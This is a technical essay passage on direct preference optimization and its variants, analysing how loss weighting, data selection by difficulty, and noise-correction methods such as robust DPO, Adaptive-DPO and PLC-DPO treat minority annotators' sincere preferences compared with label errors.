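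Developers often fill the pool with answers from the model they are training, so the model's existing tendencies affect which comparisons count most. Chen and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of this process on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, and updated the reference policy between rounds. Stronger feedback from one round to the next drove the policy towards a single response when the preferences had a clear order, and could make the policy oscillate when they were cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors.

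Even when labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly, DPO can misrank responses if the policy cannot give each one its own score. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives a one-parameter example in which pair counts of 5, 5 and 50 lead DPO to rank the best response last. The paper explains that DPO finds the closest fit among the scores the policy can represent, weighting each pair's misfit by its number of comparisons. A policy that could score each response freely would have ranked them correctly whatever the counts.

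### Losses designed for other voting rules

One can also start from a voting rule and look for a loss that matches it. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) does this for two rules based on majorities. Copeland's rule ranks a response by how many others it beats by majority, minus how many it loses to. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. Both would put A first in the example of the 60 and the 40. Unlike the Borda count, both always select a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other by majority, if there is one.

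Their soft Kemeny loss is sigmoid(−z/t), which is the sigmoid loss with an adjustable temperature t. Their soft Copeland loss is

−tanh(s · (sigmoid(z/t) − 1/2)) + (c/2) · z²

where s sets the steepness and c is a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. The table gives the pair weights for t = 1 and s = 4, leaving out the penalty.

| Loss | z = −4 | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
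| Logistic (DPO) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Soft Kemeny | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Soft Copeland | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Both new curves peak at zero, so a minority judgment loses weight as the policy moves against it, whereas under DPO it would gain weight. Under DPO, the minority's judgments that C is better than A help B. With the new curves, those judgments lose weight as the policy favours A more strongly over C, so A can win.

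This takes time, however. Every label has the same weight at the first step, so that step moves responses according to their Borda counts under any of these losses. With the soft Kemeny loss and freely adjustable scores, B leads at first and A overtakes it later, so a short training run could stop while B is still ahead.

The two losses are more alike than their names suggest. When s is large and the penalty is small, the soft Copeland loss is close to −1 for each label that agrees with the scores and +1 for each label that contradicts them. Minimising the total then means contradicting as few labels as possible, which is Kemeny's rule. An and colleagues prove a limit theorem about Copeland counts, but they calculate the wins and losses from the learned scores, and the theorem does not show that these match the annotators' majorities. They also class the hinge loss as Borda-like, although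 it ties A and B in the example and the Borda count does not.

The experiments used synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, and fitted one score per alternative rather than training a language model. The soft Copeland loss reliably found the Copeland winner where majorities were stable, but was erratic near ties. The soft Kemeny loss came closer to Kemeny's ranking than the logistic loss did. When the preferences came from a mixture of hidden groups, the soft Kemeny loss always found the Condorcet winner, which the logistic loss often missed.

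The logistic loss stayed far from Kemeny's ranking even when the alternatives had a consistent underlying order of utility. This gap is hard to attribute to the voting rule, because the Borda count and Kemeny's rule agree in that case if the chance of winning rises with the difference in utility. It more likely came from sampling noise or incomplete optimisation. An and colleagues say they have not studied how the losses behave with limited data or in full-scale training.

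### When ranking a response first makes it less likely

Even when DPO ranks responses in the Borda order, adding an annotator who ranks a response first can lower that response's probability. The Borda count never lowers a response's standing this way, because the new annotator gives their first choice more points than any other response.

Holliday and colleagues prove this with three annotators who rank three responses X-Z-Y, Z-X-Y and Z-Y-X. DPO's scores give X odds of 3.14 to one of beating Y. A fourth annotator then ranks them X-Y-Z, and the odds fall to exactly 3 to one. None of the first three annotators placed Y above Z, so the policy gave that judgment only a 9% chance. DPO therefore gives the fourth annotator's preference for Y over Z a weight of 0.91, and the preference for X over Y a weight of 0.24. After training converges again, Y's score has risen more than X's.

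Whether this hurts X depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gives all the responses equal probability and beta is 0.1, the fourth annotator succeeds in raising X's probability from 0.001% to 50%, level with Z. But if the reference policy makes Z so improbable that only X and Y matter, and favours Y over X by 75,000 to one, training multiplies the odds of X over Y by about 94,000 without the fourth annotator and 59,000 with them. Adding the annotator therefore lowers X's probability from 56% to 44%.

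To find out how often real rankings produce this effect, Holliday and colleagues used the CoVal rankings, which form 1,399 sets from 1,078 prompts. As reference policies, they used the probabilities three base models gave the responses, rescaled to sum to one. They then calculated the policy DPO would reach with and without each annotator.

In one case, Mistral Nemo gave nearly all the probability to one response before training and about one part in 80 trillion to another. Adding an annotator who ranked the improbable response first caused its probability after training to fall from 0.87 to 0.27. In a case with Qwen2.5, a response's probability rose from 0.07 to 0.999 when an added annotator ranked it last.

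The table counts the sets in which at least one annotator lowered a response's probability by ranking it first, or raised it by ranking it last. The change had to be at least one percentage point, at beta = 0.1. A set is sensitive if removing one annotator changes the probability of that person's first or last choice by at least one percentage point in either direction. The final column covers the 1,320 sets for which DPO has a well-defined solution.

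| Reference model | Sensitive sets | Sets with a wrong-way effect | Share of sensitive sets | Share of all 1,320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 158 | 22 | 14% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 105 | 16 | 15% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 | 107 | 21 | 20% | 1.6% |

Holliday and colleagues emphasise the share of sensitive sets, arguing that rarity is hardly reassuring if it arises only because one annotator seldom matters. That is a fair standard for judging DPO as a voting rule, but the last column is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many prompts have the problem. Most wrong-way effects were also much smaller than the two extreme cases, with a median of roughly 5 to 10 percentage points.

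Large effects depend on a lopsided reference policy. With an even one, Holliday and colleagues found only negligible effects for DPO. At beta = 0.1, the leading response then usually gets nearly all the probability, with or without any one annotator. They found similar results with a less concentrated reference policy, made in effect by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling. This test was limited because a probability of one in 100 trillion still becomes only one in 10 million.

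The effect also appears in trained models. Holliday and colleagues used DPO to train a separate small add-on to the model for each set of rankings where they had calculated a noticeable change. This reproduced 18 of 19 predicted cases in Qwen2.5, 20 of 21 in Qwen3 and all 27 in Mistral Nemo. Separate training prevents prompts from interfering with one another, as they would in ordinary training. When they trained a single add-on for Qwen2.5 on 154 sets together, the probabilities were further from the calculated ones, so the frequencies in the table may not carry over to a model trained on many prompts.

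They also describe a loss that prevents this effect. It modifies the squared loss so that the target gap between two responses is proportional to the difference in their Borda points. Each new ranking adds a fixed number of points, so ranking a response first can never lower its probability, whatever the reference policy. But the gaps grow as more people rank the same responses, so a prompt with many annotators would end up with a more one-sided policy than a prompt with few, even if opinion were split in the same proportions.

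## Favouring hard pairs or easy pairs

DPO gives its largest weights to hard pairs, which the current model ranks against their labels or can barely separate. In 2025 several research groups tried to improve on this. Some found that models improve when training gives hard pairs less weight or omits them, while others found that a small set of hard pairs can replace a whole dataset. If annotators with uncommon views produce many of the hard pairs, the weight given to these pairs affects how much influence those annotators have.

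### FocalPO's weight

Because DPO rarely corrects pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly, as Chen and colleagues found, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, propose giving misranked pairs less weight. They multiply the DPO loss by p^gamma, where p = sigmoid(z) is the policy's implied probability for the label:

f(z) = −p^gamma · ln p

The factor is close to 1 for a well-learned pair and approaches 0 for a badly misranked one. Since the slope of p is p(1 − p), the product rule gives

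pair weight = p^gamma · (1 − p) · (1 + gamma · ln p)

When gamma is zero, this is DPO's weight, 1 − p. The last bracket comes from the change in p^gamma as the policy changes. The bracket is negative when ln p is below −1/gamma, and a training step would then push the policy further from the label. A programmer could avoid this by treating p^gamma as a constant at each step, but Liu and colleagues include the extra term in their gradient.

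In practice, the weight never becomes negative. At the paper's gamma of 0.05, that would require p below about two in a billion, or z below −20. With the beta of 0.01 used for one of the two models, training would have to shift the odds against the label by a factor of e^2000 to reach that margin.

The table compares the weights with DPO's. The last row shows the opposite loss, which Liu and colleagues also tried. It multiplies the DPO loss by 1 − p, which emphasises misranked pairs.

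| Loss | z = −8 | z = −4 | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| FocalPO, gamma = 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| DPO loss × (1 − p) | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Liu and colleagues describe FocalPO's weights as a bell-shaped curve that is highest for margins close to zero, but the peak in their formula is at a margin of about z = −2.2. It would be at zero only if gamma were about 0.42. A pair at −2 weighs six times as much as a pair at 2, compared with seven times under DPO, so FocalPO as tested still favours hard pairs, but slightly less than DPO does.

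For annotators who split 70/30, this moves the resting margin from 0.85 to 0.94. At beta = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the majority's response by about 12,500 instead of 4,800, a difference users would not notice.

Liu and colleagues tested FocalPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers. FocalPO raised the win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-Instruct 8B and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral 7B. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder prompts, the gains were smaller, at 1.5 and 0.7 points.

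The loss that emphasised misranked pairs did worse than DPO. However, it gives a pair at −2 about 36 times the weight of a pair at 2, so the experiment compared a slight reduction in DPO's emphasis on hard pairs with a fivefold increase. The result is evidence against a much steeper weight, but it doesn't show whether a slightly greater emphasis would do harm.

### Selecting pairs before training

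Leaving a pair out amounts to giving it zero weight at every step. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, leave out hard pairs, arguing that these pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the data into random halves, trains a model on each half with DPO, and computes each model's loss on the half it was not trained on. They repeat this three times and average each pair's losses to measure its difficulty. They then train the final model on the easiest pairs, from easiest to hardest.

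Training on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs, raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3 8B. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as ordering them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because Gao and colleagues chose to keep half the pairs after experiments on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, though with a different judge.

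The selection also lowered Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 14.5%, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of mathematical pairs, which are often hard, and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. When they kept 60% of the pairs, the score was 28.6%.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, go further and keep only the 10% of pairs with the clearest preferences. They measure each pair's margin twice, with an external reward model and with a small model that they trained by DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They convert each margin into a rough probability that the label is right, and combine the two:

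combined probability = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, so strong disagreement from one source is enough to exclude a pair. With this method, called BeeS, Llama-3 8B scored 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.3% using all of UltraFeedback and 12.3% using a random tenth of it.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the reverse. They compute margins with a published DPO-trained Llama-3 model and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They reason that DPO gives these pairs larger gradients and so a stronger learning signal. However, a larger gradient does not necessarily help, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that heavily weighted pairs tended to help less.

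Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on selections from four datasets. The hardest tenth of the pairs roughly matched the full data on two datasets and beat it by 1.1 and 2.4 points on the others. A random tenth scored only 0.9 to 1.3 points below the hardest tenth, so much of the saving came from a tenth of the data being nearly enough, however they chose it. But when they trained reward models on Skywork, one of the four datasets, the hardest tenth gave 61.4% accuracy on reasoning questions, compared with 83.5% for the full data.

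The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Pairs used | Model | Ordinary DPO, all pairs | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FocalPO | All, reweighted | Mistral 7B | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| Selective DPO | Easiest 50% | Mistral 7B | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| BeeS | Clearest 10% | Llama-3 8B | 17.3% | 19.5% |
| Difficulty-based selection | Hardest 10% | Tulu 3 8B | 18.4% | 18.4% |

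The first two rows start from the same Mistral checkpoint, yet their results for ordinary DPO differ by 5.5 points. That difference is larger than the gain in any row except the second, so we can't tell from the table which method is best.

### Whether definitions explain the conflict

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, suggest that both sides may be right because they measure different margins. The explicit margin is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses. The implicit margin is how far the model in training separates them. A pair with a large explicit margin and a small implicit one offers the most to learn, since the preference is clear and the model has not yet picked it up. They score each pair by

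|explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

and keep the top 40%. DPO's margin is zero before training, so for the implicit margin they use the average log-probability per word fragment, which measures what the model already tends to write. Their selection beat a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 for two models.

The absolute values are meant to exclude suspected errors. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. The absolute values reduce this pair's score from 11.7, nearly seven times the average, to 0.7. They also keep the score the same when the label is swapped, so if two annotators disagreed about a pair, the method would keep both judgments or drop both.

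Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for hard pairs. They prove that always training on the pair furthest from its target margin takes less than half as many steps as sampling pairs at random. But the proof assumes that preferences follow a single set of true scores, so it does not cover annotators with conflicting preferences.

Gao and colleagues use the implicit margin, as do Qi and colleagues, so the distinction between explicit and implicit margins cannot reconcile them. Gao and colleagues measure difficulty by the DPO loss, so their easiest pairs have the highest margins, while Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the lowest. Qi and colleagues' theoretical argument focuses on close calls and treats negative margins as undesirable, but their rule ranks pairs by signed margin and so selects the most badly misranked first. If the scoring model misranks more than a tenth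 of the dataset, the selection contains no close calls.

Deng and colleagues tested nearly the same rule and got very different results. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on sets of 2,000 pairs chosen by implicit margin. The pairs came from UltraFeedback and from two datasets with human labels: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers.

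| Dataset | Random | Largest margins | Near zero | Most negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 47% | 31% | 43% | 20% |
| Helpful and Harmless | 84% | 92% | 81% | 32% |
| UltraFeedback | 83% | 90% | 77% | 37% |

Pairs with the most negative margins did far worse than random pairs on every dataset. Pairs with the largest margins did best on two datasets, but did worse than random pairs on TL;DR.

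The choice of scoring model may explain the disagreement. Deng and colleagues used a model trained on a sample of the same dataset, so a strongly negative margin meant that a label went against the dataset's usual pattern. Qi and colleagues used a model that others had already aligned, so its margins may partly reflect a different standard. They also made larger selections and trained a bigger model. No experiment has separated these explanations.

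Part of the benefit of large margins may come from the quality of the preferred responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that pairs with a wide gap in quality also tend to have better preferred responses. They used a reward model to score responses to UltraFeedback prompts, built datasets that varied the two properties separately, and trained a Tulu 3 model on each. Improving the preferred responses while holding the gap roughly constant raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with identical preferred responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

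This finding makes the size of the margin less important, but selection still favours some annotators over others. A developer who selects for quality would use the reward model's scores to judge which responses are good, and so would discard sincere preferences for responses that score poorly.

### Who is behind a hard pair

A pair may be hard because the annotator clicked carelessly, the two responses are about equally good, the question is too difficult for the model, or the annotator has uncommon views. A margin near zero suggests that the responses are about equally good, though it may also mean that the model cannot judge the question. A strongly negative margin could result from a careless click, a question that is too difficult for the model, or an annotator's uncommon views.

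Gao and colleagues' best evidence that capacity matters comes from training Qwen models of three sizes on about 7,000 pairs. The share of pairs that gave the best results rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. Careless labels should not become more useful as a model grows, so at least some of the hard pairs probably had sound labels.

They also reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of the same collection, and performance did not recover. This makes it unlikely that most of those labels were wrong, but many still could have been. If a third were wrong, reversing all the labels would have corrected that third and made the rest wrong.

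Gao and colleagues printed three pairs from each of three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the rejected response is a gushing reply full of giggles and bouncing. The middle group has correct labels but includes long addition and translation from Japanese into Filipino. One of the hardest pairs asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a short text, and the label favours a reply that begins "Oh my gosh!" over the plain answer "Yes". Gao and colleagues think this label is likely to be wrong, and it probably is. But someone who sincerely enjoyed chatty replies would produce the same kind of pair, and its label would contradict what the model has learned from the other pairs.

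When Deng and colleagues trained only on pairs with strongly negative margins, the loss fell about as quickly as it did on pairs with large positive ones. It should have fallen more slowly if most of the negative-margin pairs had been random clicks or questions too hard for the model. Instead, the pairs seem to follow a consistent pattern that conflicts with the rest of the data. This pattern could come from a group of annotators with unusual tastes or from a systematic fault in the labelling, such as a habit of rewarding padded answers.

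When people sincerely disagree, selecting pairs by difficulty can remove one side's labels entirely. Suppose the dataset consists of the 100 comparisons in the 70/30 example and the scoring model has settled at z = 0.85. Each majority label then has a loss of 0.36 and each minority label a loss of 1.20. Selective DPO would keep 50 majority labels and no minority ones, so the final model would train on labels that looked unanimous. Difficulty-based selection would keep ten labels, all from the minority, and train the model to prefer B. Real datasets rarely have so many labels for one pair, but the same could happen across similar prompts if the minority's tastes are consistent.

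None of the six papers breaks down its main results by annotator, and this would be impossible for much of the data. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and reward models labelled the data Huang and colleagues used, so the hard pairs there don't reflect any person's uncommon views. Both Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues used some human labels, but they reported only overall scores.

The benchmarks could not have revealed a loss to minorities either. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model as judge and average its verdicts over all prompts. If the judge's preferences match the majority's, removing the minority's labels does not lower the score and may raise it. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge even for the datasets with human labels. On TL;DR, it preferred the summaries of the model trained on their selected pairs 83% of the time, compared with 37% for the model trained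 on all the data. It is unknown whether the people who labelled TL;DR would agree.

Repeated judgments from identifiable annotators would help separate the causes. A careless annotator would often choose differently when shown the same pair again. On a close call, annotators would split roughly evenly. An annotator with uncommon views would give the same answer each time and disagree with the others in similar ways on related prompts.

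## Treating disagreement as label noise

Many methods for learning from preferences assume that some labels are wrong and try to correct for them. *ROPO* (2024), which presents one such method, puts the share of noisy labels at 20% to 40%, and counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. Such an estimate can include sincere minority judgments, for instance if it is calculated from how often annotators disagree. A correction based on it may then reduce the influence of those judgments.

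### Why the labels cannot settle the matter

Suppose once more that 70 of 100 annotators label A as better than B. If each label has a chance eps of coming out reversed, then

observed share for A = (1 − eps) × true share + eps × (1 − true share)

The true share is 70% if there are no errors, 75% if the error rate is 10%, and 100% if it is 30%. In the last case, everyone prefers A and thirty people mislabelled the pair. The labels look the same in all three cases. A thousand more labels would measure the left-hand side more precisely, but the equation would still have two unknowns. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so even the 70% must be inferred from similar pairs.

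*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) lets the error rate differ between people who prefer A and people who prefer B, which adds a third unknown. It also shows that DPO can reach the true share, whatever it is, if labels for A and labels for B are weighted in the right ratio. To move the result from 70% to 75%, each label for A would need 9/7 times the weight of a label for B. Correcting for noise therefore means deciding how much each side's labels should count, and that decision depends on an error rate that can't be determined from the labels.

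Qu and colleagues try to learn the weights without a set of verified labels. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and favour weights that lead the model to predict the same preference for both versions. But a model's predictions can be consistent across the two versions whether they match the majority's preferences or the minority's.

### Conservative and robust DPO

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two corrections that assume the same error rate for every pair. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, softens the labels. It treats each label for A as a fraction 1 − eps of a label for A plus a fraction eps of a label for B. If L(z) is the ordinary DPO loss, the new loss is

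(1 − eps) · L(z) + eps · L(−z)

Robust DPO, their own method, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

[(1 − eps) · L(z) − eps · L(−z)] / (1 − 2 · eps)

If labels really are reversed at random at the rate eps, this loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on the correct labels.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents the two pair weights side by side. Conservative DPO subtracts eps from DPO's weight, giving sigmoid(−z) − eps. Robust DPO adds a constant, giving sigmoid(−z) + eps/(1 − 2 · eps). The table shows how each affects the 70/30 split. The target is the policy's implied probability that an annotator prefers A once the pulls balance, and the odds are for beta = 0.1.

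| Assumed error rate | Conservative DPO: target | Change in the odds of A | Robust DPO: target | Change in the odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | × 4,800 | 70% | × 4,800 |
| 10% | 66% | × 760 | 75% | × 59,000 |
| 20% | 62% | × 130 | 83% | × 9.8 million |
| 30% | 58% | × 25 | 100% | grows without limit |

Conservative DPO and robust DPO correct for the same problem but move the result in opposite directions. Conservative DPO makes the model less sure of every label, which pulls the target towards an even split and happens to help the minority. If a tenth of the labels really were wrong, the true share would be 75%, but conservative DPO moves the target the wrong way, to 66%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues designed robust DPO to remove this bias.

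Robust DPO adds the same constant to the weight of every label, so the majority gains more total weight because it has more labels. At an assumed error rate of 10%, the constant is 0.125, which adds 8.75 to the majority's total weight and 3.75 to the minority's. At 30%, the constant is 0.75, and the majority has more total weight at every margin, so the thirty labels for B no longer stop the policy from moving further away from B. This is the right result if those labels were mistakes, but it erases the minority's view if they were sincere.

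The constant also doesn't shrink as the model learns a pair, so robust DPO at a 10% rate always gives the pair a weight of at least 0.125. If a pair has only one label, or all its labels agree, nothing slows the growth of its margin. The constant slope of unlikelihood training had a similar effect in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, though the constant here is smaller. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues nevertheless found that robust DPO withstood reversed labels better than DPO or conservative DPO on film reviews and the Anthropic dialogues.

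Their theory assumes the developer knows the error rate. In practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying several rates and testing each on held-out data. But held-out labels from the same annotators would contain the same unexplained 30%, so a good fit to them could not show which part is error.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that is less sensitive to the exact noise rate. They prove that overestimating the rate does no harm, and advise setting it high enough to cover whatever noise there may be. The proof assumes that the true preference on every pair is unanimous. If 30% of annotators sincerely prefer B to A, any assumed rate of 30% or more makes the loss push towards A without limit. Following the advice therefore amounts to ignoring minorities up to the size of the assumed rate.

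Xu and colleagues estimate a separate error rate for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how improbable they are under the model, and the margin. If the estimate exceeds 50%, training reverses the label. They justify this by assuming that people's judgments follow one "general human intention model" and that errors come from outside it, through distraction or tampering. Under this assumption, a sincere but different preference looks like a distracted annotator's error.

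### Adaptive-DPO and niche taste

In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explicitly target sincere minority preferences as well as errors. They work with image generators and define minority samples as labels that depart from the consensus. Some of these labels are errors, caused by laziness or a misunderstanding of the task. Others express what they call "valid but niche preferences", which may reflect culture, style or personal taste.

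They illustrate both with pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between two images made from the same prompt. One prompt asks for the Titanic sinking into a glass of water, and the label favours an image that Zhang and colleagues consider obviously worse. The other asks for "a human girl who used to be a cat". They showed this pair to 25 people, of whom 18 preferred the left image and 7 (28%) preferred the right, which is the one the dataset's label favours. With only 25 people, the true majority could be anywhere from just over 50% to nearly 90%.

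One experiment tested how minority samples affect training by reversing a random share of the labels and then training Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, with a version of DPO for image generators. The results were scored with ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences to rate generated images. The average score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.05 with 10% reversed, 0.00 with 20% and −0.05 with 30%. The model had scored −0.15 before preference training, so reversing a fifth of the labels removed about half of DPO's gain.

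Their remedy, Adaptive-DPO, estimates how likely each pair is to be a minority sample. It compares the current model with a running average of its earlier versions. Let d be the margin before multiplication by beta, as each version computes it. Then

bias = 1 − average of sigmoid(15 · d)

instability = variance of d between versions

u = bias × instability

factor = 1 / (1 + k · u)

The factor multiplies the pair's DPO loss. With k = 10, the setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it halves the loss for a pair with u = 0.1. A second term raises the target margin for pairs with a low u, so the model learns the apparent majority's labels more firmly. Leaving this term out lowered the ImageReward score only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.41.

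Zhang and colleagues call the two components "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but both describe how versions of one model rank the pair and use no information about annotators. Because the formula multiplies them, a pair loses weight only if it has some of both. A pair that the model consistently ranks wrongly would keep nearly all its weight, while one whose margin keeps falling during training would lose it. Yao and colleagues saw margins fall this way for the least common opinions in their survey data.

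The table gives ImageReward scores on 500 validation prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and for SDXL, a larger model.

| Training | SD 1.5, original labels | SD 1.5, 20% reversed | SDXL, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | – | 0.51 |
| DPO | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Robust DPO | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Preferred images only | 0.31 | – | 0.59 |
| Adaptive-DPO | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

Adaptive-DPO did better with a fifth of the labels reversed than DPO did with the original labels, which suggests that part of the gain has little to do with noise. On the smaller model, simply training on the preferred images also beat DPO, so DPO was a weak baseline there. On SDXL, Adaptive-DPO beat robust DPO by only 0.02.

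### The case for suppression

Zhang and colleagues have good reasons to suppress minority samples. People mostly want the same things from an image generator, such as pictures that match the prompt and hands with the right number of fingers. Labels that reward botched images make the model worse for everyone, including people with unusual tastes, and DPO increases the harm by giving those labels extra weight. Following the majority also pleases more users, with images as with text.

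The Adaptive-DPO paper also tests the obvious alternative of cleaning the data first. It relabels every pair by a vote among four scoring models and the original label, then trains with DPO on the relabelled pairs. The ImageReward score rose to 0.32, still well below Adaptive-DPO's 0.43, even though ImageReward was one of the voters. Relabelling also took more computing time in total than Adaptive-DPO.

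This is a strong case for suppressing errors. The case for suppressing niche taste is weaker, because it rests only on pleasing more people. The experiments with reversed labels do not strengthen it, because random reversal affects clear pairs as often as doubtful ones. Reversing a clear pair marks a botched image as the better one, a judgment hardly anyone would sincerely make. Sincere dissent is more likely on pairs like the one with the girl who used to be a cat. The fall from 0.16 to 0.00 therefore measures the harm done by errors.

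Random reversals also have no pattern. People who share a taste prefer the same kinds of image across prompts, so a model can learn their preferences, but it can only memorise random reversals. A method that detects random reversals may also flag a coherent minority's judgments, and if it does, it will systematically disadvantage that minority.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial minority samples are "intrinsically different" from real ones, whose distribution may depend on question difficulty or data quality. They treat the results on the original labels as the realistic test. But nobody knows which of those labels are errors. ImageReward measures general appeal, so the scores show that suppression brought the images closer to common taste, which was the aim. To learn what was lost, one would have to ask people like the seven who chose the right-hand image which model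 they prefer.

They also suggest that text is simpler, with criteria such as length or accuracy, and that minority labels on text are therefore mainly errors. That may be true for questions with a correct answer, but it is hard to believe for requests for advice, humour or political opinion.

### Noise tests in 2026

Three 2026 methods for language models also reduce the influence of suspect labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs with unstable margins. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts labels into clean, flipped and tied. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights individual word fragments instead of whole pairs. The table shows how each group tested its method.

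| Method | Noise added to the labels | Test with real disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| GAPO | Random reversals; reversals that favour shorter answers | None |
| PLC-DPO | Random reversals; pairs of equal quality | How it sorts pairs on which annotators disagreed |
| PORT | Random reversals; reversals that are likelier on close pairs | None |

GAPO starts each step by shifting the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin of the current batch. It measures how far each pair's own margin falls, undoes the shift, and gives the pair the weight

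beta · sigmoid(gamma − beta · fall)

where gamma is a fixed setting. Its margin is the difference in average log-probability per word fragment, without a reference policy.

If two annotators gave opposite labels to one pair in the same batch, one margin would fall by exactly as much as the other rose. The label that went against the batch's general direction would get the larger weight, so GAPO's formula does not inherently give dissenting labels less weight. But in practice, Cho, Kim and Kim found that 99.4% of pairs leaned the same way as their batch, and the ranking of pairs depended mostly on the size of their gradients.

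GAPO was tested on Pythia-2.8B using the Anthropic dialogues. With 40% of the labels reversed at random, it ranked 59.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 57.0% for DPO and 58.8% for Dr.DPO, another method designed for noisy labels. In a second test, labels were reversed according to response length, creating a bias towards shorter answers. With 20% of labels reversed, GAPO's accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 54.3% for DPO and 49.2% for Dr.DPO.

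The length test resembles real disagreement more closely, because a group of annotators who preferred brief answers could produce similar labels. The scoring rule would rate a model that learned this preference as less accurate and one that did not learn it as robust. If the labels had come from real people, the same result would have shown that GAPO was better at ignoring their preference.

Cho, Kim and Kim also checked which labels GAPO suppressed when 20% were reversed at random. Reversed labels made up 30.1% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9% of the fifth with the highest. Nearly 70% of the most suppressed labels had therefore not been reversed, and they warn against treating the weight as a noise detector. Some of the unreversed labels may be original mistakes and others may be sincere minority judgments, but the experiment provides no way to distinguish them.

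PLC-DPO goes further, because it can reverse a label. It trains with ordinary DPO for a while, then standardises each pair's margin by subtracting the recent average and dividing by the recent spread. From the result, s, it computes three scores:

clean: s / t₁ + constant

flipped: −s / t₁ + constant

tied: −|s| / t₂ + constant

It converts these into shares that sum to one. The clean share weights the DPO loss, the flipped share weights the same loss with the label reversed, and the tied share weights a term that pushes the margin towards zero. With equal constants and both t's set to 1, it would treat a pair one unit below the average as 79% flipped. Cho, Ahn and Yun then blend this loss with ordinary DPO, giving it more weight where one share clearly dominates.

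A sincere minority label whose margin has fallen well below the average would thus count largely as a vote for the other side. Reversal also accounts for most of the benefit. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate against DPO, averaged over four sets of prompts, was 59.0% with the full method and 51.6% without the flipped category.

The method does find artificial errors. After Cho, Ahn and Yun reversed 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the average flipped share was 0.47 for the reversed labels and 0.20 for the rest. When they replaced up to 30% of the pairs with pairs of equal quality, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. Neither test involved disagreement between people, because GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels.

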